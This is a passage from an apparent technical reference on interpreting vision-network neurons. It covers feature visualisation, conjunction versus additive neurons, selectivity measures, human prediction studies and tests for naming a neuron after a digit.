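Weighted sums without a threshold have the same problem when there are two or more inputs. For example, 0.9a + 0.1b and 0.1a + 0.9b are both lowest at (0, 0) and highest at (1, 1), but the first gives 0.9 for pink alone and the second gives 0.1. The lowest and highest points fully determine a straight-line function only if it has one input.

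The theorem is about guarantees and doesn't show that typical neurons in trained networks behave as badly as the counterexamples. Researchers also usually look at more than two images. The argument from the bias is narrower but harder to dismiss, because it requires only an ordinary neuron with a slightly different bias rather than a strange function.

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose optimised images are misleading. In one, a small added circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or an artificial image. A neuron for feathers still responds to photographs of feathers, but its optimised image shows a donut. Adding the circuit to all the class neurons of InceptionV1 reduced accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a layer of ResNet-50, they gave 512 units nearly identical optimised images without changing the network's accuracy. This second method adds filters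 with a strongly negative bias, which keeps them inactive for photographs, so they become active only at the much higher activations that feature visualisation produces.

Their other experiment used an unmodified network, InceptionV1. For each class in the last layer, they compared the activity that the optimised image caused in earlier layers with the activity caused by photographs of that class. Through the first two thirds of the network, the similarity was about as low as between photographs of different classes, and it rose in the last third. So an optimised image can excite a neuron by a route that photographs rarely use. The experiment covered only class neurons, whose images depend on many layers, so the effect may well be smaller for an early neuron that detects an arc.

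Knowing all of a neuron's responses would remove most of this ambiguity, but some disagreement about labels would remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were so small that the researchers could check every candidate explanation. They found that many different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that there were several valid ways to describe the neurons in a given part as logic gates.

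Whether a neuron is described as an "and" or an "or" depends on which activations count as "on". A neuron might respond with 0 when neither property is present, 0.5 when only one is, and 1.5 when both are. It is an "or" if everything above 0.25 counts as "on", and an "and" if only values above 1 do. People who agree on these responses may therefore still disagree about whether the neuron needs both properties.

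### Two unrelated things in one picture

The optimised image of a polysemantic neuron can also combine unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Optimising for varied images produced cats, foxes and cars, but the neuron probably doesn't need a cat and a car together.

The mistake is much easier to make with a colour and a shape. A neuron may respond independently to pink patches and to arcs. In the optimised image, the two can merge into a pink arc that looks like one feature, whereas a cat and a car would remain separate objects. If the neuron adds the two responses, the pink arc is also the image that activates it most, so the search has worked correctly.

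Looking at combinations of neurons instead can reduce the problem. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, studied 256 neurons at an early stage of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They scored each neuron by how similar its five most exciting dataset images were, and found that weighted combinations of neurons scored higher. It was also easier to predict which of two images would be more exciting for the combinations than for single neurons, and this advantage was greatest when Klindt and colleagues measured similarity by average colour alone.

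These results suggest that mixed colours are a common reason why neurons are hard to interpret. But neither a high score nor a high colour selectivity index distinguishes a conjunction detector from an additive neuron.

### What the neuron needs to be absent

An optimised image also leaves out whatever suppresses the neuron. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. The "colour but not shape" neuron in the first table of this reference is an example. Its optimised image is a pink patch with no arc, but a neuron that only detects pink can have the same optimised image, so an observer cannot tell whether an arc would lower the neuron's activation or have no effect on it.

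Absences can even imitate a conjunction. Let g be 1 when a stroke is green and l be 1 when it is straight, and consider a neuron with the response

max(0, 1 − g − l)

A neuron could give 1 for a pink arc and 0 for a green arc, a straight pink stroke and a straight green stroke, so that its conjunction index is 1. If it also gave 1 for a blank image, it would need neither pink nor an arc. Its optimised image would be leftover noise, with no green and no straight lines.

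Hesse and colleagues propose searching instead for the image that gives the lowest pre-activation. For the neuron above, that image would be a straight green stroke, which shows what suppresses it. For the "colour but not shape" neuron, the image would contain an arc, which distinguishes it from a plain pink detector.

One demonstration of the problem used small images with 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels. Half of the images also contained one green pixel, and a simple network learned to detect whether it was there. The dataset patches that most activated the "no green pixel" output showed only the other colours, while the patches that activated it least showed the green pixel.

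They then looked for the same effect in ImageNet classifiers. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each. The patch was either random or one of those that activated the channel least. The table gives the average activation.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least exciting patch |
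|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

The difference between the two kinds of patch was statistically significant for all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. Features of border collies activated one ResNet-50 channel, and features of Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppressed it.

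The results make it likely that most optimised images leave out something that matters to the neuron, but how much it matters is less clear. For the two convolutional networks, the activation is averaged over all positions and can be negative, so a patch with a very low activation of its own will pull the average down even if the response to the rest of the photograph stays the same. The effect was also considerably smaller in the middle of ResNet-50 than near its beginning and end. All the patches came from real photographs, so the ImageNet experiment doesn't test how informative an artificial minimised image would be.

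Neither minimising nor maximising a neuron's pre-activation can show whether the neuron needs both the colour and the shape. Changing the bias shifts the pre-activation by the same amount for every image, so an additive neuron and a conjunction detector that differ only in their bias have the same minimising image and the same maximising image.

Optimised images can help identify a filter that multiplies a colour match by a shape match. The earlier filter for pink arcs has its lowest pre-activation, −6, for a green arc with red beside it, which is the arc from its maximised image with the colours reversed. A later neuron that adds a pink signal to an arc signal, both of which are zero or positive, reaches its minimum for any image with neither pink nor an arc, so its minimised image would show no particular pattern. An arc that appears in both images in opposite colours therefore suggests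 a product, though an experimenter would still have to check the responses.

### How well people predict a neuron's responses

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether optimised images help people to predict what a neuron does, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants chose which of two photographs excites a channel of InceptionV1 more. One photograph was among the most exciting in the dataset and the other among the least. As a guide, the participants saw nine images that excite the channel strongly and nine that excite it weakly. These were either optimised images or photographs.

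In the first experiment, with 10 participants, accuracy was 82% with optimised images, 92% with photographs, and close to the chance level of 50% with no guide. Correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, photographs again did better, with 91% accuracy against 72% for optimised images. Experts did no better than other people. When the guide was a single image that strongly excited the neuron, which is how many publications present a neuron, accuracy fell to about 65% for an optimised image and 73% for a photograph.

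These figures show that optimised images contain useful information, but the task does not require people to know how two properties combine. Suppose one photograph contains a pink arc and the other has neither pink nor an arc. A participant who thinks the neuron needs both properties will choose the pink arc, and so will one who thinks each property helps. They would disagree about a green arc, but for an additive neuron a green arc is neither among the most exciting images nor among the least.

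Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task on a much larger scale, collecting over 130,000 responses for 767 units in nine networks. Photographs helped people more than optimised images did in every network. With photographs as a guide, people were right about 80% of the time, but accuracy fell sharply when the two images to choose from were less extreme. This suggests that a gallery of the images that excite a unit most is a poor guide to intermediate cases, such as the green arc.

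Even the scores for extreme images may overstate how well the method works. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, ran a similar task with photographs, but replaced the strongly exciting images in the guide with ones from the middle of the range, which reveal little about the feature. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because they could rule out the wrong answer by its resemblance to the weakly exciting images. The true baseline can therefore be above 50%, and it differs between networks. Since Borowski and colleagues used a different network, these figures can't simply be subtracted from their results.

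People's confidence is not a reliable guide either. In their main experiment, Colin and colleagues asked people to describe features of six vision transformers, using an optimised image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but their descriptions of them agreed less than for any other network.

An experiment on occlusion comes closer to the question of what a neuron needs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took photographs that strongly excited a unit of InceptionV1 and covered part of each with a 90 × 90 pixel square. They made two versions, with the square in the place that reduced the activation most and in the place that reduced it least. Participants, 323 of them recruited online, had to choose the version that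 excited the unit more. Each saw one of five kinds of guide:

| Guide | Accuracy of online participants | Accuracy of two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine optimised images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine photographs | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture of the two | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the important part | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Optimised images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Simple rules that use neither did almost as well. Always choosing the version that hides less of the main object was correct 63% of the time, as was always choosing the one in which the square covers the plainer area.

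Predicting the effect of an intervention tests understanding much better than choosing between extremes does. But covering a pink arc removes the colour and the shape together, so someone could score perfectly on this task without knowing whether the neuron needs both. Testing that requires an intervention that changes one property and leaves the other alone.

Newer methods make pictures that people understand more easily. *VITAL* (2025) reports a study with 58 participants, who described its images more accurately than those of MACO, an older method. The median similarity between descriptions and correct answers was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL's images. A clearer picture of a pink arc makes the arc easier to recognise, but the neuron's threshold still has no effect on the picture.

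### Causes and how they combine

The main defence of optimised images is that they separate what causes a response from what merely occurs alongside it. *Feature Visualization* made this case in 2017, before any of these experiments. It does not claim that one image is enough, and it treats varied images as a source of hypotheses to check against dataset examples.

The defence is partly convincing for coloured digits. If every 5 is pink, the dataset examples for our neuron may all be complete pink 5s. An optimised image with a pink arc but no flat top or upright stroke suggests that the rest of the digit isn't needed to activate the neuron, which those examples could not show.

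But pink and the arc both cause the response in an additive neuron, just as they do in a conjunction detector. A method could separate causes from correlates perfectly and still not show whether one cause is enough, so the defence and the argument from the bias are compatible.

The human experiments count against the broad claim that optimised images help people understand causes better than photographs do, but they count less against the narrower claim about confounded data. All of them used networks trained on large collections of photographs, in which colours and shapes occur in many combinations, so photographs already give people a fair chance to work out what matters. Borowski and colleagues also tested people only on photographs, which may favour photographs as a guide, though they reply that people mostly want to know how networks handle natural images. A fairer test of the narrow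 claim would use a dataset in which every 5 is pink and ask people to predict a neuron's response to a green 5.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always combining it with other methods, such as dataset examples. They add that even this combination may be unreliable, because someone can manipulate which dataset examples excite a neuron most.

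## When does a shape fragment justify naming a digit?

Even if a neuron turns out to need both pink and an arc, it doesn't follow that it detects the digit 5. Several digits share any one arc, and a pink arc narrows the choice to 5 only in a dataset where no other digit is pink. People who call something "the 5 neuron" may also mean quite different things by it:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
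| The neuron responds to an arc | Its responses to arcs that belong to no digit, compared with straight strokes of the same colour and amount of ink |
| The neuron responds to images of 5 | Its responses to a whole dataset, counting the 5s it misses and the other digits that excite it |
| The network uses the neuron to decide "5" | The weights from the neuron towards each answer, and what happens to the answers when someone removes it |

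Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A neuron that responds to the lower bowl of a 5 misses 5s with a flat bowl and responds to many 3s. A neuron could respond to every 5 and nothing else, yet have no effect on the network's answer because its outgoing weights are all zero. And if every 5 in the training set was pink, the network may identify 5s largely through a neuron that ignores shape. An optimised image mainly supports the claim about the arc.

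### How weakly an arc identifies a digit

Suppose a neuron detects a right-bulging arc in the upper half of a figure. The table gives invented but plausible frequencies in each digit for this arc, for a similar arc in the lower half (like the one in the running example), and for the absence of any stroke on the left.

| Digit | Upper arc | Lower arc | Nothing on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
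| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The frequencies for the upper arc add up to 3.65. If all ten digits are equally common, the probability that an image with this arc is a 3 is 0.9 / 3.65, or about 25%, and the probability that it is a 2 is the same. The arc is evidence for a 3, since it raises the probability from 10%, but calling the neuron a "3 detector" would be wrong for about three quarters of the images that excite it. The probability that an image with the lower arc is a 5 is similar, at 0.9 / 3.8, or about 24%.

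Combinations of fragments identify a digit much more reliably than single fragments. If the properties are independent within each digit, one can multiply their frequencies. An image with both arcs then has a 51% probability of being a 3, and most of the rest are 8s and 9s. If there is also nothing on the left, the probability rises to 90%. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the parts of a real handwritten digit depend on each other.

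The jump from 51% to 90% comes from what is absent, which an optimised image does not show. The same picture of two arcs could come from a neuron that responds to both 3s and 8s, or from one that is suppressed by any stroke on the left. So the picture can also make a neuron look less specific to one digit than it is.

### Measures that overstate selectivity

Counting responses over a whole dataset sounds like a straightforward way to check a name, but the result depends heavily on how one counts. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained*, compared several measures on the same neurons of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, using the 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly. Three of the measures are:

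- **Precision** is the share of the 60 most exciting images that belong to one class. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if this was above 0.75.
- **Class-conditional mean activation selectivity** (CCMAS) compares the average response to a class, μ₁, with the average response to everything else, μ₀. It is (μ₁ − μ₀) / (μ₁ + μ₀).
- **Informedness** is the share of the class above a chosen threshold minus the share of all other images above it. The threshold is the one that makes this difference largest.

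A hypothetical neuron outputs 1 for every upper arc and 0 otherwise. Its average response is 0.9 to 3s and 0.31 to other digits, which gives it a CCMAS of 0.49 and an informedness of 0.59 for the digit 3. Its scores for the digit 2 are exactly the same, which can't be determined from the scores for 3 alone.

A neuron can have a very high CCMAS even if it misses most of its class. If a neuron has an activation of 1 for 19% of 5s and 1% of other digits, and 0 otherwise, its CCMAS is 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.9, although it misses 81% of the 5s. This may help explain why Gale and colleagues found that 1,487 of 2,239 units in one late layer had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

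A unit that seemed to detect Monarch butterflies shows that precision has the same weakness. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 were Monarchs, a precision of 0.98. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the dataset, and the unit did not respond at all to 72 others. At the threshold with the highest informedness (0.82), more than 99% of the images above it were not Monarchs. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes. An orange-and-black pattern is an obvious candidate. If that is the feature, this may be another neuron that combines a colour with a spatial arrangement.

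The figure of 99% sounds worse than it is, because Monarchs were less than 0.2% of the photographs. A threshold that let through a tenth of the other images would let through about 72,000 of them, compared with at most 1,241 Monarchs. Among 1,000 digits with 100 of each kind, a neuron that responds to 90% of 5s and 8% of other digits also has an informedness of 0.82, but only 72 of its 162 responses are mistakes. Because the share of mistakes depends on how common the class is, a comparison between networks should include informedness or the two rates used to calculate it.

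Gale and colleagues consider how selective an "object detector" must be a matter of terminology. They suggest one reasonable standard, which is that at some threshold the neuron responds to most images of the class and most of the images it responds to belong to the class. Under the invented frequencies, a neuron that responds to the upper arc would fail this standard as a detector of 3s, because only 25% of the images with the arc are 3s. A neuron that responds only to both arcs together would barely pass, since it would respond to 81% of 3s and 51% of the images it responds to would be 3s. If it also required an empty left side, it would pass easily, with 73% and 90%.

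But when each digit has its own colour and only 5s are pink, a neuron that detects pink and ignores shape scores perfectly on every measure of how well it detects 5s, and so meets even the strictest standard. No measure computed on these images can distinguish it from a neuron that detects the shape of a 5, because pink and 5 always occur together.

### Two neurons that both looked like "pink 5"

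Sarkar and colleagues separated colour from shape in a three-layer network trained on coloured digits. They used Deephys, a tool they built to compare what a network's neurons respond to on familiar data and on changed data. They examined the 50 neurons in the layer before the output, using dataset examples rather than optimised images. With the original colours, neurons 2 and 34 appeared tuned to a pink 5, and neuron 4 to a green 0. The researchers then swapped the colours among the digits.

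| Neuron | Apparent preference | What it followed | Highest response, as a share of the earlier maximum | Upper limit on the conjunction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | pink 5 | shape | 71.3% | 0.29 |
| 34 | pink 5 | colour | 83.5% | 0.17 |
| 4 | green 0 | colour | 91% | 0.09 |

Neurons 2 and 34 both appeared to prefer a pink 5, but calling them both "pink 5" neurons hides a difference between them. Neuron 2 still preferred the shape when the colour changed, and neuron 34 still preferred the colour when the digit changed.

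The last column and the following argument are inferences from the percentages, not results of the experiment. A permutation that takes pink away from 5 leaves no pink 5s in the data, so a neuron that strictly required both pink and the shape of a 5 should have fallen almost to zero. The different behaviour of neurons 2 and 34 indicates that the permutation did take pink away, since otherwise there would have been no way to tell that one followed the shape and the other the colour. Neither neuron came anywhere near zero, which suggests that neither strictly required both.

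The upper limits come from setting the earlier maximum to 1 and treating it as the response to both properties. Neuron 2's response to the shape alone is 0.713, so its conjunction index can be at most 1 − 0.713, or 0.29, as long as pink alone doesn't lower its response. The same reasoning applies to the other two neurons, using their responses to the colour alone. By this measure, all three are much closer to additive neurons, or to detectors of a single property, than to strict conjunction detectors.

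This could be wrong in several ways, most importantly because a permutation removes the pink 5 but may leave a pink arc. If 3s became pink, both pink and a lower arc would still be present in almost every pink image, so a neuron that requires both would seem to follow colour, as neuron 34 did. The result is therefore good evidence that neuron 34 doesn't need a whole 5, but weaker evidence that it doesn't need an arc. If the 1s had become pink instead, a response of 83.5% would also be good evidence that it doesn't need an arc. The new colour of the 5s matters similarly for neuron 2. A filter that weights only the red channel responds alike to yellow and pink, so a neuron that relies on it could require a colour and still respond to a yellow 5.

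The percentages also compare maximum responses, and a maximum can come from one unusual image. A pink 7 with a strongly curved tail might excite a pink-arc neuron almost as much as a 5 does, while the other pink 7s don't excite it at all. It would be safer to compare the average response, or the share of images whose response exceeds some threshold.

The drops are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Neuron 2 lost 28.7% of its maximum, which might mean that pink helps, or only that the new colour was darker. Neuron 4 lost 9%, which could be only because the new digit had less ink than a 0.

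Of the three neurons, neuron 2 is the best candidate for being named after a digit. The permuted data still contained 3s, many with the same lower bowl, yet the neuron's response followed the 5s, which suggests that it responds to more than the bowl. But the images that most excited the Monarch unit were also almost all Monarchs, so naming neuron 2 after the 5 would require counting the 5s it misses and the other digits it responds to.

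### Labels that say too much or too little

A label can also be wrong about how much of an object a neuron detects. "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" sorts the network's early neurons into families and compares some of them with labels from Network Dissection, an automatic method that matches neurons with concepts. For one neuron in the fifth layer, the closest match was "cat", but the neuron appeared to detect whiskers that point to the left. The label wrongly implies that the neuron needs the rest of the animal, and it leaves out the direction of the whiskers.

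Network Dissection's scoring makes such labels likely. As Gale and colleagues describe it, the method uses 60,000 images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. It divides the number of pixels where the concept and the neuron's activity overlap by the number that either covers. A neuron can be labelled with a concept if the score is above 0.04. If whiskers cover 5% of every cat, a neuron that is active only on whiskers scores 0.05 for "cat", which is enough for that label.

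A neuron for the lower arc of a digit would pass more easily. Suppose the arc makes up 40% of the ink in any digit that contains it. With the frequencies in the earlier table, and one image of each digit, the neuron's activity covers the equivalent of 0.36 of a digit's ink in the 5 and 1.16 digits' ink in the other images. Its score for "5" is 0.36 / (1 + 1.16), or 0.17, which is four times the threshold and the same as its score for "3".

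In one public puzzle, even the way a small network used its neurons did not settle what to call them. The network sorted MNIST digits into two classes by a secret rule, which solvers had to find. When the solvers made optimised images for the 200 neurons in one layer, they mostly noticed images that looked like a 1 or like the negative of a 1. They called these neurons "1 detectors" and "anti-1 detectors", and counted 48 of the first and 31 of the second. The remaining 121 neurons did nothing.

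The 48 neurons detect similarity to one particular image of a 1 in the dataset. The solvers multiplied each pixel of an image by the corresponding pixel of this template (after subtracting mid-grey) and added up the products. Images with very high or very low totals belonged to one class, and the rest to the other. This rule matched the network's classifications for 96.2% of the images. About 17,000 of the 60,000 images counted as similar to the template, but only 6,742 of the images in MNIST's training set are 1s. So at least 10,000 of the images that excite the "1 detectors" must be other digits with ink in the right places. A 1 that slants differently from the template, meanwhile, may match it poorly.

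The solvers had strong evidence that the network uses both groups. When they set the 31 "anti-1" neurons to their lowest values in the dataset, the network did no better than chance on images similar to the negative. Doing the same to the 48 "1" neurons hardly changed its performance on those images. Their first attempt, which set neurons to zero, was misleading because the "anti-1" neurons are not normally at zero when inactive. These experiments confirm how the neurons affect the network's answer, but they don't establish whether "1" is a good description of the images that excite them, and the count of 1s in the dataset suggests it isn't.

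Even an output neuron, whose name comes from the training labels, can respond to images in which people don't see the digit. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used LeNet, a convolutional network that misclassified 0.94% of MNIST digits. They generated images with an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps those that the network classifies most confidently. Within 50 generations, it had produced images for every digit that looked like static to people but that LeNet classified as the digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

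When Nguyen and colleagues restricted the search to images with regular patterns, people still saw no digits, but some fragments recurred. Images that LeNet classified as 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those classified as 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half. Their explanation is that the search needs only the features that distinguish a class from the others, not everything typical of it. Photographic classes gave similar results, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". Some of the images also fooled a second network, so different networks must partly rely on the same features.

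The 99.99% confidence is less impressive than it sounds, because LeNet calculates it from the differences between its ten scores. If the other nine scores are equal, a lead of about 11.4 gives 99.99%, whether the winning score is high or all ten are very low. A horizontal bar may therefore be poor evidence for a 2 and even worse evidence for every other digit. An ordinary digit dataset would hardly ever reveal this, since every image in it shows a digit.

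A neuron may be a detector of 5s even if its optimised image lacks a complete 5. LeNet's output neurons separate real digits with an error rate below 1%, yet the images that drive them to extreme confidence needn't contain any digit.

### Seeing a figure that isn't there

A person who sees a digit in an optimised image may be supplying part of it. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) showed people white noise, which has no structure. In one experiment the observers firmly believed that they saw the letter S, and in another a smile on a face. They then used reverse correlation, which in its simplest form takes the average of the noise images in which a person reports seeing the figure and subtracts the average of the others. Because the noise itself contained no figure, the difference showed the shape that the observers had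 in mind.

The experiment doesn't imply that the pink arc is imaginary, because an optimised image is not pure noise. The risk is that a viewer will imagine the rest of the digit. A search that starts from noise often leaves faint specks and stray strokes around the main pattern, and someone who knows that the network reads digits can easily see the flat top of a 5 in them. The first experiment is especially close to this case because an S looks very much like a 5.

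People can agree on the wrong name for a neuron. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers panels of 100 optimised images for each of 3,299 AlexNet units and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. Five or six people saw each panel. For one convolutional unit, all of them thought the panel showed objects, which they named "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most was of a dog, a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average response was "monitor". The unit therefore responds strongly to at least one dog, but "dog detector" would be a bad summary of its behaviour.

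A researcher who suspects that a neuron detects 5s could show its optimised image to people who don't know the network was trained on digits and ask what they see, allowing "nothing recognisable" as an answer. If they describe an arc, expecting digits probably led the researcher to see a 5. If they say "5", the image probably contains most of a 5, though the neuron may not need all of it.

### When a neuron does deserve a digit's name

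None of this means that names of objects are always mistaken. In the same experiment, output units did far better than hidden ones:

| Layer of AlexNet | Panels that people judged to show an object | Units for which at least 80% of people said so | Of those units, people's name matched the class of the most exciting image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| First fully connected layer | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
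| Output layer | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

Training pushes each output neuron towards one class, so one would expect a high match there. The optimised images came from a generator that tends to produce realistic pictures, which probably helped people recognise objects in all three layers. The generator can't easily explain the difference between the layers, because the researchers used the same one for each.

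Closeness to the output isn't enough to justify naming a digit, however. The Monarch unit was in the first of AlexNet's fully connected layers, with only one more hidden layer between it and the output. A neuron there can use information from the whole image, so it could detect a complete digit, which an early filter can't. But the network can recognise a 5 without a hidden neuron that detects the complete digit, because the output neuron can add up several partial signals.

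Some hidden neurons in other networks do fully justify a name. Gale and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time, that learned to recall series of words. Some of their units responded more to every word with a particular letter, such as "j", than to any word without it. Such units did not appear when the same kind of network learned words one at a time, possibly because a network that has to hold several items at once would otherwise confuse their overlapping patterns. A digit classifier processes one digit at a time, so it does not have this problem, although the difference in size between the recurrent networks and AlexNet could also explain the contrast.

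The outgoing weights offer another route to a name. In a network whose last hidden layer feeds the output directly, the score for digit k is

zₖ = bₖ + wₖ₁h₁ + wₖ₂h₂ + …

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the responses of the hidden neurons. Adding the same number to all ten weights of one neuron leaves the network's probabilities unchanged, so a large weight towards 5 means nothing until one compares it with the weights towards the other digits.

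Suppose a lower-arc neuron has a weight of 2 towards both 3 and 5 and 0 towards the other digits, and that the other evidence is neutral. A response of 1 raises the probability of a 5 from 10% to 32%. A stronger response raises it further, but never above 50%, because the score for 3 rises equally. If the weight towards 3 were 0, a response of 1 would raise the probability to 45%, and a strong enough response could bring it close to 100%. That neuron could fairly be described as "evidence for 5", because it favours a single digit.

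A pink detector can have exactly those weights in a network trained on pink 5s, and removing it might even ruin the network's recognition of 5s. So "evidence for 5" describes the neuron's effect on the network's answer, not what it responds to, which is pink.

Removing a unit tests that effect more directly, but the results can seem to conflict if one looks only at total accuracy. Gale and colleagues cite one study in which units with a high CCMAS were not especially important to the network's performance, and another in which removing the most selective units harmed the corresponding classes more than others. Both findings can be true because total accuracy averages over all classes. If a removal lowers the accuracy for one class by 40 percentage points, total accuracy falls by only 0.04 points with 1,000 equally common classes, and by 4 points with ten. Researchers should therefore report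 the accuracy for each digit separately.

Naming a hidden neuron "5" seems justified if it receives input from the whole figure and responds to most 5s in every colour, including colours that 5s never had in training. Most of the images that excite it should also be 5s, with 3s, 6s and 8s counted separately because they often share the lower bowl. If the name is also meant to describe the neuron's role, its weights should favour 5 over those digits, and removing it should harm recognition of 5s more than recognition of the others. A neuron that meets the shape conditions but responds only when the 5 is pink would deserve the name "pink 5". If a neuron responds equally to pink 3s and pink 5s, "pink lower arc" is more accurate, even if the network uses it mainly to recognise 5s.

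## Which tests show that both properties are needed?

The best evidence that a neuron needs both a colour and a shape is that it barely responds to images with only one of them. An experimenter can draw such images even if the training data contained none. Examining the neuron's weights can then show why one property isn't enough, and removing the neuron shows whether the network uses it. Automated methods can describe many more neurons, but most never test images with only one property.

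### Choosing the images

For the pink-arc neuron, the two-by-two test requires four groups of images:

1. pink arcs that bulge to the right (both)
2. pink strokes of other shapes, such as straight lines, corners and arcs that bulge to the left (colour only)
3. right-bulging arcs in other colours of equal brightness (shape only)
4. the other shapes in the other colours (neither)

All strokes should have the same amount of ink and the same brightness, because a difference in either could be mistaken for a preference for a shape or a colour. The red, green and blue values of the pink in the running example add up to 2, and several other colours have the same total. The table shows how well these colours match two of the first-layer filters described earlier.

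| Colour | Filter that weights only red | Filter with red minus green |
|---|---|---|
| Pink (1, ½, ½) | 1 | ½ |
| Light green (½, 1, ½) | ½ | −½ |
| Light blue (½, ½, 1) | ½ | 0 |
| Yellow (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Magenta (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

If pink were compared only with light green and light blue, the red-only filter would seem to prefer pink by two to one, but yellow matches it as well as pink does. Magenta matches the second filter better than pink does, so "pink" only roughly describes that filter's preference.

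The response also depends on exactly where a stroke lies, so a straight stroke may score low only because it is one pixel away from the best position. It is safer to draw every stroke at several positions, such as a three-by-three grid of one-pixel shifts, and keep the highest response. Five shapes, five colours, nine positions and ten variations of width and curvature make 2,250 images, which a small network can process in seconds.

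### Two results

Suppose one neuron's average response is 10 to a pink arc, 1 to pink alone, 2 to the arc alone and 0 to neither. Its conjunction index is (10 − 1 − 2 + 0) / 10 = 0.7. A second neuron's responses to the same conditions are 10, 4, 6 and 0, which gives an index of (10 − 4 − 6 + 0) / 10 = 0. Both neurons respond equally strongly to the pink arc, but the second neuron's response is the sum of its responses to pink alone and to the arc alone.

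The first neuron comes close to needing both properties, but averages can hide exceptions. An average response of 1 to pink strokes could mean that nine shapes give 0 and a pink corner gives 10. One clear exception like this would show that the neuron doesn't need both properties, so experimenters should report the highest response in each group as well as the average.

Researchers should also record the pre-activations. For the neuron that adds two signals and has a threshold of 1.5, these are 0.5 with both properties, −0.5 with either one alone and −1.5 with neither. The index's numerator is then 0, but the responses after ReLU give an index of 1, so the threshold creates the conjunction. A first-layer filter that multiplies a colour match by a shape match is nonadditive even before ReLU. For pink and white strokes, it can give 1.5 when both properties are present and 0 otherwise. Pre-activations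 also show how firmly a neuron requires both properties. If pink alone leaves it only 0.01 below its threshold, a slightly more vivid pink will probably make it respond.

### Contrast, ceilings and sample size

The same neuron can have very different indexes for faint and vivid strokes. The table shows this for a neuron that adds a colour signal and a curve signal and has a threshold of 0.5.

| Strength of each signal | Colour only | Shape only | Both | Index |
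|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.14 |

Faint test strokes would make this neuron look like a strict conjunction detector. The main test should use strokes as vivid as those in the dataset. Fainter and stronger versions should be included to show the range over which the result holds.

Saturation causes the opposite error in networks that cap every response, for example at 6. With that cap, the additive neuron above would give 6, 4, 6 and 0, for an index of −0.67, and look more like an either-or neuron. The other neuron's index would fall from 0.7 to 0.5. Measuring pre-activations avoids the problem, because the network applies the cap afterwards.

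The test also needs enough images. If responses within each group have a standard deviation of 2, the additive neuron's index has a standard error of about 0.2 with four independent images per group and 0.04 with 100 per group. With four images per group, an experimenter could easily measure an index of 0.3 for a neuron whose true index is 0.

The variety of images matters as well as their number. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in monkeys, warns that traditional experiments with hundreds to thousands of images may miss the ones that a neuron responds to most strongly, and so make it look less selective than it is. If our neuron doesn't respond to any of the four groups, the arcs may have had the wrong curvature. It helps to start from an image known to excite the neuron and simplify it step by step.

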